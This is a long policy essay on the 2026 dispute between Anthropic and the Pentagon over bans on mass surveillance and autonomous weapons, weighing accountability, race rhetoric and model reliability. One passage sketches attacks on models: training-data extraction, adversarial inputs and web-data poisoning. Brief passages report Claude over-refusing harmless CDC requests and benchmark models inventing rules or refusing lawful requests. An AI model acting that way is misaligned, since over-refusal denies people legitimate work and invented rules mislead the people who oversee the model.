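The accountability argument is about who should set the limits, and it doesn't depend on rivalry with China. If China gave up military AI, the developers' case for lifting their bans would be much weaker, but a company would still be setting limits that voters had not chosen. Michael does cite China, and the rivalry makes the matter more urgent for him. The Republic reported that he saw Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to competing with rivals such as China in autonomous drones, and that he wants a "reliable, steady partner".

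The accountability argument could even lead to stricter limits. If Congress banned autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to obey, regardless of what China built. Gantt and Hegseth both want public authorities to set the rules, but Gantt hopes for legal limits much like Anthropic's.

Under this argument, a company should not set any red lines of its own. The developers' case requires a company to judge which governments deserve help and with what. If those judgments belong to the government instead, a supplier that keeps two prohibitions makes the same mistake as one that keeps twenty. This helps explain why the talks could fail after Anthropic had given up nearly everything else.

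Thompson prefers a harsher argument that doesn't depend on democracy. Amodei has likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, no state will tolerate a private company controlling it independently. In his view, Anthropic must accept a subservient position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

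Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replies in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) that this argument may predict what powerful states do but cannot justify it. He also doubts that it describes the Pentagon's motive. He argues that a government afraid of private power would have sought rules for the whole industry rather than punish one company and offer its rivals looser terms.

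### The executive is only part of a democracy

Michael's account of democratic rule-making begins with Congress, but Hegseth created the "any lawful use" requirement by memorandum, and he or a successor can withdraw it the same way. Michael says existing safeguards for autonomous weapons are enough, citing regulations the Pentagon itself issued. Yet in his memorandum, Hegseth directs Michael's own office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". If the board's power extends to the rules on autonomy, the officials who cite those rules as a safeguard could also waive them.

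Michael can cite more law on surveillance, but much of that law may have depended on agencies being short of staff. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), imagines a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. An intelligence agency would assign someone that rare only to its most important targets, whereas a model can handle every dialect at once, and listening to one more person costs almost nothing.

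The Pentagon's supporters can answer that imperfect accountability is better than none. Congress can hold hearings on the Pentagon, cut its funds and change the law, but voters have no such power over Anthropic's board. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants companies to govern military AI. It is weaker against a company that only withholds its product, because Anthropic cannot order a strike or stop other companies from supplying the Pentagon.

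Elected governments also change their minds, and their members disagree. In July 2025, Trump's Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract while both limits were in force. Hegseth was entitled to seek new terms, but accountable officials in an elected administration had apparently accepted the old ones. In September 2026, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

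Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome such limits because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. A poll can't replace legislation, but this one makes it harder for officials to argue that company limits go against what the public wants.

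### Declining, vetoing and selling with conditions

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". But Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

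Thayer's concession narrows the dispute. Wiblin likewise argues that democracy lets the public choose its leaders but does not oblige anyone to supply those leaders for every purpose. He agrees that Anthropic's conditions could be a reasonable ground for the government to end the contract and find a less restrictive supplier. The remaining question is whether a company that remains a supplier and keeps its conditions holds a veto.

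A company's refusal to supply a government works as a veto only if the government can't buy the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If those vendors could do the same work, Anthropic had no veto either. But Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on Anthropic and needed time to bring in others. For some months, then, a refusal by Anthropic was closer to a veto than Hegseth's remark suggests.

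Gantt calls restrictions on how customers use a product "legal and commonplace", although he would not extend them to fundamental questions of privacy and national security. Software companies routinely limit how customers copy or share their products, but they do it to protect themselves. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance looks more like public policy because it protects other people. Restrictions set by sellers were also less of an issue in the past because, as Rostoum notes, the Pentagon either built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production.

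AFPI's better argument is that once a company is "materially intertwined" with security operations, the government may treat the company's conditions as a supply-chain concern (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). A military can't replace a model as easily as a standard bolt, because its engineers have to reconnect software and test it again, and its staff have to learn what the new model gets wrong.

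The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. By September 10, about six months after that order, it had moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Six months is a long time in a war, but the move suggests that the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was not permanent. The interchangeable components that Hegseth ordered should make the next replacement faster.

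A contract can also require a supplier to give notice before it leaves. Wiblin says that Anthropic's contract already prevented it from cutting the military off suddenly, and that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another vendor. But a notice requirement does not help an officer who, in an emergency, needs to use a model for a purpose the contract forbids. Anthropic could not have blocked such a use of Claude technically, so the officer could have broken the contract and dealt with the legal dispute later. Still, a military can reasonably object to a rule that its officers would have to break in an emergency.

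By October 2026 Michael was threatening AI companies with more than the loss of a contract. *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, in The Information, reports that he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers to check those that don't cooperate with the government. If cooperation means selling on the Pentagon's terms, his threat takes back the freedom to decline that Thayer conceded. Rostoum observes that Chinese law requires firms to support the state's objectives, while American law compels them only in limited cases, such as foreign surveillance, where telecom companies must help, and production during a crisis. Because Congress wrote those exceptions, they have a better claim to democratic authority than an official's threat.

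## The case for defense work with a few fixed prohibitions

In a statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic said it hoped to keep serving the Pentagon "with our two requested safeguards in place". Amodei, who wrote the statement, accepts that the government makes military decisions and that democracies need AI to defeat autocratic adversaries. But he thinks a developer should refuse to allow a few uses, even by a democracy.

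Anthropic took up defense work willingly, so its two refusals do not reflect a general objection to military work. According to Scientific American, Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, on a Palantir platform in late 2024. Amodei says the company also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

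### Where Amodei draws the lines

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them. He still wants democracies to have the stronger military and their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. His support excludes any use of AI that would make a democracy more like its autocratic adversaries.

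Anthropic's worry that autocrats may no longer need people to carry out repression applies to democracies too. The laws and customs that keep an army from turning on its own population depend partly on soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order to crush a protest. With armed drones and a model to direct them, a government might need only a handful of loyal people to carry out that order.

Amodei lists four tools that tend to favor autocracy. He calls two of them, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, "bright red lines" and "entirely illegitimate". He finds the other two, fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, harder to judge because a democracy may need them to defend itself. He therefore asks for "extreme care and scrutiny" and for guardrails against abuse.

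The limits Anthropic defended in February, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, don't match this list. Anthropic made its limit on autonomous warfare, one of the essay's harder cases, a condition of sale, but did not do the same for propaganda, one of the essay's two bright lines. Amodei did not explain the difference in his statement. Perhaps the Pentagon had never asked to use Claude for propaganda, but Anthropic had considered the subject before, when it kept its ban on disinformation campaigns in its 2024 exceptions for government agencies.

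### Weapons that are not reliable enough

Amodei's main public reason for the limit on weapons is that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as he wrote in February. He had told Michael the same in their emails, based on how Anthropic had trained and tested Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that a language model can reflect mistaken judgments in its training data or depart from its developers' goals, and that the risk is greater when the model acts with little or no supervision.

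Suppose an analyst asks a model to identify a vehicle in a drone image, and the model mislabels an ambulance as an armored car. The analyst can look again and catch the mistake. If the same model controls the drone's weapons, the mistake can kill the people in the ambulance before anyone checks the image.

This reason can stop applying as AI becomes more reliable. Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, but by his account the department did not accept. Greater skill alone may not be enough, though, because a model can outperform people on average and still fail in strange cases. Amodei describes training a model to follow instructions as "more an art than a science".

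He also has a political reason for caution about these weapons, which he develops more fully in the essay than in the statement. He fears that having too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a small group run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Better models increase this danger because more accurate drones are more useful to someone seizing power. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), Anthropic's demand for a human in the kill chain partly addresses the threat. The solution does seem only partial, since a single loyal officer who approved every strike would hardly be a check on their commander. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

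### Surveillance that the law did not foresee

The first reason to prohibit domestic surveillance is political. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that lawmakers had not foreseen the change. In his clearest example, from the essay, the US government records every conversation that people hold in public, such as on a street corner. He thinks this would probably be constitutional. Until recently no agency could have sorted through the recordings, but a model could transcribe and compare them all and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

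In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, similarly said that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical, but that AI has made it trivial.

The main dispute in the final negotiations was a practical version of this problem. The Decoder, citing reports in The Atlantic and The New York Times, writes that the Pentagon was ready on the last day to remove phrases such as "as appropriate" that would have let it reinterpret its commitments. But Michael still wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including location data. US agencies can already buy much of this data without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented them from collecting it.

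Anthropic gave the Pentagon a technical reason here too, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove that worry, but it would make the political worry more serious, because a government could find its opponents more easily with a model that reads millions of conversations accurately.

Amodei's political reason is that the law has not caught up with AI and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The first part could also expire if Congress passed the civil liberties legislation he says he would support, or if the Constitution were amended, which he also mentions. But if Congress held hearings and then explicitly allowed agencies to run AI over purchased data on everyone, the law would also have caught up, and Anthropic could only answer that an elected legislature had made an undemocratic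 choice. That would be much harder to defend than its position in 2026, when Congress had not decided the matter.

### Employees, officers and theologians

The clearest support for both limits came from employees of Anthropic's rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. In a passage Fortune (2026) quoted on February 27, the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company". They feared that each company would give in because it expected the others to.

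On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity. As quoted by Newswav, they called the technical concerns behind the red lines "legitimate and widely recognised within our scientific community". They wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" and that such systems "should not be available" to a government that wants to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

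The wording changes from "cannot" to "should not", which weakens the employees' authority. They know better than most people what the models can do, but they have no more standing than other voters on how far a government should watch its citizens.

The employees' third argument is that "in the absence of public law", the requirements developers impose are "a vital safeguard" against "catastrophic misuse" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This partly answers Gantt, who worries that private limits will replace public ones. The employees defend private limits as a stopgap, but they don't show that a stopgap makes Congress any more likely to act. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that employees of the two companies told the district court in June that lethal weapons operating without human oversight pose several risks.

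The signatories had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor, which makes their view more credible than Anthropic's own. But they were a small, self-selected part of the two workforces and did not speak for their employers. In a leaked memo quoted by Gizmodo, Amodei harshly criticized how a rival had handled its employees' concerns, writing that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity" rather than helping to produce "safety theater" for the benefit of employees.

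The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers and former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists. But the case was about whether the Pentagon could exclude the company, which the appeals court allowed in September 2026. A retired general could oppose the exclusion and still want fully autonomous weapons, so these briefs are weaker evidence of support for the limits than the employees' brief.

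### Two refusals among many permissions

Critics of military AI find the two limits too narrow. In March, four organizations that supported neither side in the lawsuit told the district court that Anthropic's red line on autonomous warfare does not address the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026).

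A model could rank 200 buildings by how likely they are to contain fighters, and an officer could approve or reject each one in 20 seconds. This is not fully autonomous warfare, because a person makes every decision, but the families in those buildings are hardly any safer. Amodei's technical reason also applies here, because a model that is too unreliable to choose targets will also make unreliable recommendations. The families' safety then depends on how carefully the officer checks them.

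The line can also seem arbitrary because Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, although an attack on a power grid can kill people too. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records it sued to obtain, describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and four AI companies, including Anthropic. Given that relationship, the two exceptions can look like a small moral concession.

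The political reason is the best reply to the charge that the prohibitions are arbitrary. On this view, both prohibited uses take away people's means of resisting their own government, while most other military uses don't. Files on every citizen or an army that needs no soldiers would help an American president stay in power unlawfully, whereas an American cyberattack on a foreign military would not, by itself. The reply answers the charge, but anyone who makes it has to concede the critics' main point, that the limits do little for civilians in a war zone, because protecting those civilians isn't the limits' main purpose.

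Even a principled line can be hard to apply. During the talks, the two sides considered a workaround, keeping Anthropic's models in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves, but it did not lead to an agreement. A model in a distant data center can still pick a target and send it to a drone, so where the software runs does not determine who makes the decision.

### What happens when the models are ready

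People who believe that a machine should never decide to kill have reason to distrust Anthropic's objection that AI is "not reliable enough". It suggests that the company will agree to such weapons once tests go well, and the joint research it has offered would make that happen sooner. In his statement, Amodei does not give an error rate that a weapon would have to achieve or say who would judge the results.

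In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. If such systems also proved reliable, Anthropic's only remaining argument for this limit would be the "fingers on the button" one. Testing a weapon's accuracy would not address that argument. Addressing it would require rules about how many people must consent to an attack and which institutions can stop one, and Amodei has not said what rules would be enough.

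Letting a prohibition expire also has advantages. Amodei admits in a footnote to the essay that Anthropic has learned from its own voluntary safety rules how easy it is to be too rigid, by drawing lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". A prohibition that ends when the weapon passes agreed tests would be less likely to outlast its purpose. It would also give the Pentagon a goal to work toward, provided Anthropic stated the tests in advance.

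### People outside the United States

Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans. The limit itself would not stop an agency from using Claude to compile a file on every adult in Lisbon. Amodei says that the company supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and the Pentagon's terms already allowed such work.

There is a case for treating surveillance of foreigners differently. Democracies learn about planned attacks by spying abroad, and an American government can't use files on Portuguese citizens to silence American voters. But Portugal is a democracy too, and a foreign power that knows the private lives of its politicians could blackmail them. Amodei also goes further in the essay than in his contract, arguing that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity, a category that covers victims of any nationality.

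Some supporters of the limits knowingly made the same compromise. Around the time of Anthropic's refusal, employees of Google's AI divisions sent Jeff Dean a petition asking for similar red lines. The New York Times reported that the petition had a footnote in which they said many signatories opposed "warrantless surveillance of any citizens of the world". They had left this out of their demands "to increase the probability of achieving our request".

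### Who knows what the military needs

Michael objects that nobody can write the exceptions in advance, least of all a software company. He told Pirate Wires that the two sides kept going through scenarios until he said, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". He added that the Pentagon already has its own restrictions and safety tests.

Missile defense was Michael's main example. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he was outraged by Amodei's answer to a question about hypersonic missiles. Anthropic disputes his account and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that its proposed terms allowed missile defense. If so, the limit would not have blocked the use Michael cared about most. Still, the two sides left the same conversation with opposite ideas of what the limit covered,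 which supports his complaint about ambiguity.

Amodei says that Anthropic sees the technology up close and that the law has not kept up with it, but he doesn't claim to know the military's needs. He also says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". Prohibiting a whole category of uses requires less knowledge of operations than reviewing each mission would. It also gives commanders more warning of what is ruled out, if they can tell what falls into the category.

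He also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. This is weak evidence, since an officer who gave up on a task because of the terms might never have told the company. The Pentagon is better placed to know, but Michael's best-known examples, the drone swarm and the missile, are both hypothetical. According to an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24, and said that other vendors had never raised them.

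## The case against the loosening: profit, eroding limits and the language of a race

Some critics of military AI were unimpressed by Anthropic's stand. One is Heidy Khlaaf, the safety specialist who had questioned OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She calls Anthropic's position "safety theater", the phrase Amodei had used about a rival. She argues that a model too unreliable to fire a weapon is also too unreliable to recommend a target.

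Her complaint is part of a wider case against the loosening. Critics make four claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the security argument is a pretext for sales, that each exception to a ban makes the next one easier, that talk of a race with China helps to start one, and that commercial models are unfit for targeting and leave the militaries that use them vulnerable.

### A threat that helps to sell

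In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official later concluded the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it alongside others. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In its comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

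*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which the public accepts risks to privacy and security for now, and the country can impose rules from a position of strength once it has a durable lead. The bargain has no obvious end, since a company can always say that the lead is not yet large enough.

Companies also cite the same threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's plan for beating China suits its own business. Zena Assaad, an Australian engineering lecturer, wrote in Asia Times in February 2025 that nobody had made clear how militarizing commercial AI would protect American interests. The developers' own texts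 don't explain this either.

When advocates have an interest in a conclusion, that is a reason to want independent evidence. Their interest doesn't make the conclusion false, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the technology lobby to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain. That description fits AI developers fairly well, since outsiders can't see their strongest models or their classified work.

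The claim that companies invoke national security for profit fits some of them better than others. Anthropic gave up its federal business rather than drop two prohibitions, which is hard to explain if its security argument was only a sales pitch. Defense revenue is better evidence of companies' motives than their statements about China, which can't settle the question.

### How one exception leads to the next

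Two days after Google dropped its list of forbidden applications, Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the decision a "dangerous precedent". The same day, Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) predicted a "race to the bottom". Neither organization explained in detail how one company's decision would lead to the next, but the process is fairly easy to infer.

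The erosion of limits starts with precedent. The first company to drop a ban has to defend the change, but the next company can cite the first as precedent. By February 2025, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) treated Google's decision as part of a trend. Precedent also weakens limits within a company. Once a developer has allowed an agency to use its model for foreign intelligence, it needs a new reason to refuse cyber operations against the same foreign targets.

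Competitors then match each other. If two companies sell similar models and both refuse weapons work, each loses some revenue, but together they keep good models out of weapons. If one accepts the work, the other loses just as much by refusing but prevents much less, so it has less reason to refuse even though the weapons are just as dangerous. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours after the government cut off Anthropic.

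Anthropic wrote this logic into one of its own rules the week before the article appeared, when it revised its policy on models that could cause a catastrophe. It now promises to delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The rule shows how a safety commitment can come to depend on what rivals do, though it is not about military customers.

The third step is integration. A developer that supplies an army has to build special versions of its model, hire people with security clearances and plan around the income. When the army later asks for one more permission, the developer risks losing that investment and income if it refuses. Anthropic could have declined defense work in 2024 and lost only that work. In 2026, it lost every federal customer because it refused to drop two limits. The customer becomes dependent too. Bianca Baggiarini, a lecturer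 in international relations, noted in Asia Times that the United States attacked Iran hours after Trump denounced Anthropic, reportedly using the company's software to help plan the strikes.

Staff turnover is the last step in the erosion of limits. Google wrote its 2018 principles in response to the outcry over Project Maven, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Human Rights Watch isn't sure how far Google followed them, but points out that workers could at least cite them when objecting to a project. Without that text, objectors have to argue from scratch. Employees who dislike defense work may also leave, and those hired to do it presumably accept it.

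The evidence for this step is thin. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, the host asked Khlaaf about a series of departures from OpenAI, including that of its head of ethics, and she said she couldn't speak to the reasons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed the open letter in 2026, so not all objectors had left.

A company that was learning from experience might change its rules just as often as one whose limits were eroding, but for different reasons. When Claude refused harmless requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic learned that its safeguards were blocking work nobody wanted to block, so it was reasonable to adjust them. A company that drops a limit because a rival did has learned nothing about the danger the limit addressed.

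New threats complicate this test. A war can make a weapon more valuable without making it safer, and a company may reasonably reconsider a ban for that reason. It should then be able to say what the weapon would now achieve and why other suppliers can't provide it. Its decision is more credible if it stated in advance what evidence would change its mind, and if the new rule is as definite as the old one. The NYU center calls Google's new wording on human rights "almost meaningless". Experience should sometimes show that a rule was too loose, so a company that only ever relaxes its limits is probably responding to something other than experience. Only a comparison of successive policies and contracts can show whether a company has done this.

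### How belief in a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. A race may lead developers to neglect safety and may raise the risk of war. Talking about a race can do harm before one begins, by persuading each side that the other has already started.

Suppose, for example, that the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back on military AI. The numbers are invented and represent how much the United States values each outcome. China's values mirror them.

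| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

The United States and China both like mutual restraint best, but each fears holding back alone. If American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is racing, holding back is worth 3.2 to them on average and racing is worth 2.8, so they hold back. If speeches and advertisements raise their estimate to 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. They switch when their estimate passes one in three. Chinese officials see the new American spending, raise their own estimate and race too. Both countries end up worse off, although neither has changed its goals.

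Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the belief in an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because of the actions it inspires. They connect it to the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to another. Transformer reports a small example from a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the first line of America's new AI plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

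The argument works only if both countries would rather hold back together than win. Suppose the United States and China each value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, because they prefer dominance to mutual restraint. Each then does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Calmer language would not change that. Only an agreement that each side could verify would help, and a 2018 commentary in Defense One argued that verification would be "challenging at best" and that no major military was likely to restrict itself.

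Critics think the first version is closer to the truth. Rendall and his co-authors quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgment that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

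This evidence is about AGI, and a government can ignore AGI and still put AI into its drones and missiles. The evidence therefore weakens the arguments of Altman and Amodei, who write about the most advanced systems, more than those of Karp, who writes about weapons. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI.

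Arbel and Tokson have a second objection, which applies even if the rivalry is real. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that military AI has none, because leads don't last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how the model worked, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that America has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, but that lead rests on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They think an American lead in AI is worth something, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

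Rushing to deploy AI is dangerous even when the rivalry is real. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites an argument by Geist and Lohn that the riskiest time is just after AI gains a new capability, such as tracking targets, because users haven't yet learned how it fails. Intense competition encourages states to deploy the technology during this "break-in period".

### Commercial models in the kill chain

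*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest argument that commercial models are a military liability. It criticizes policymakers for worrying about whether chatbots could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon while AI already helps armies decide whom to watch and whom to kill.

Their security argument begins with training data. Developers train large models on huge collections of text and images, which include personal information from websites and data brokers. An attacker can recover some of this material by studying a model's answers, even without access to the model's weights. A foreign intelligence service could use the personal information to identify and track people.

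Attackers can also target the model itself. If an army adapts a commercial model, its enemies can search the public version for inputs that mislead it, many of which will probably also work on the army's version. They can also plant false material on web pages that developers are likely to collect for training. Military engineers normally guard against sabotage through traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. The developer of a commercial model can't provide such a record for billions of web pages and the many contractors who graded the model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

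They suggest that militaries may need their own models, although they admit that such models would still make mistakes and could leak data. A model that the Pentagon built for itself would also have no outside developer and therefore no usage policy, so anyone who values the developers' limits would have to find another source for them.

A ban on military customers would do little to stop some leaks. Arbel and Tokson report that, by Anthropic's account, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. The companies were copying a commercial product, and could have done so even if the Pentagon had never bought it.

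Accuracy is a separate problem. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that targeting relies on a chain of algorithms, each of which passes its errors to the next. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 66% of the time. She cited an Associated Press investigation of Israel's military, in which a model translating Arabic intercepts mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, but Khlaaf worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which she expects to be worse under the time pressure of war.

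She also puts the systems' baseline accuracy at 30 to 60%, which she compares to indiscriminate targeting. In the interview, she didn't tie that figure to a particular model or task, and models have improved greatly since she and her colleagues wrote in 2024. The figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the models in use in late 2026.

The benchmark *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on scenarios drawn from military doctrine. The models were better at noticing facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at judging whether an attack was proportionate. Some invented rules to justify their answers. Others refused lawful requests, which supports Michael's complaint as much as Khlaaf's. *ARMOR 2025* calls it premature to use general models for military decisions without further controls, and recommends a separate program that checks the answers and passes doubtful cases to a person.

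Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have used the race as an excuse to decide for themselves how accurate is accurate enough. They look back to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West add that weaker standards could undermine the developers' own goal by putting the United States at a disadvantage against China, because an adversary can exploit unreliable systems.

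They also refuse to use average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A commander might reply that the alternative to a model is a tired analyst, and that if the model makes fewer fatal mistakes, more people will die if it is rejected. Both sides have a point, and settling the dispute depends on whether anyone can measure the model's rare, strange failures before it is used in a war.

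Fourteen Catholic scholars, writing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), argued to a federal appeals court in March 2026 that force in war is just only if a person judges that it is proportionate and spares noncombatants. They say such judgments require practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching", so they would reject autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". Amodei's objection is technical and would no longer apply if the weapons were that reliable. The scholars also reject the idea behind "any lawful use", because their tradition holds that a use can be legal and still wrong. They support Anthropic's two limits but do not accuse anyone of profiteering or of inventing a race.

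These objections do not apply to all military uses of AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that attention to targeting obscures AI's role in planning and coordination. A model may be suitable for scheduling truck repairs even if it is unfit to choose which building to bomb.

### The developers' replies

Developers can answer that they wrote their early bans before their models were useful to an army. A company gives up little by banning a use that its product can't serve, and it knows little about what the ban would prevent. This fits OpenAI, whose models in January 2024 had mostly indirect military uses. It doesn't fit Google, which wrote its principles after its software had already labeled drone footage for the Pentagon. A model that can help plan a strike is also worth more to an army but can do more harm, so its new abilities are a reason to rethink a limit but don't by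 themselves justify dropping it.

Their other reply is that when a firm abstains, less careful firms take its place. OpenAI's quick deal after Anthropic's exclusion partly supports this, since the Pentagon did find another supplier, but it is disputed whether OpenAI was less careful. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while Baggiarini writes that OpenAI has "largely conceded" that its limits will be legal and not ethical.

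Max Tegmark, the physicist who criticized Amodei's entente strategy, blames the companies for the race they describe. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios, arguing that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Every firm can also believe that it is the careful one, so all of them could justify taking the contract on the grounds that a less careful firm would otherwise take it. That argument is persuasive only if the careful firm keeps some limit that its replacement would not have kept. Anthropic kept such limits under its 2025 contract until the Pentagon made dropping them a condition of staying.

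## Whether a developer's refusal cedes ground to China

Developers often say that if they turn down military work, a less careful firm will take it, and that turning it down helps China. These two warnings are hard to combine. If another firm soon does the work about as well, the military loses little and China gains little. If nobody else can do it, the military loses something, but the refusal also prevents the model from being used in the way the developer objected to.

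A refusal cedes ground to China only if four things are true:

1. The refusal takes away a capability that the military would have used.
2. No other supplier provides it in time.
3. The gap matters in a contest with China.
4. China ends up better placed than it would have been anyway.

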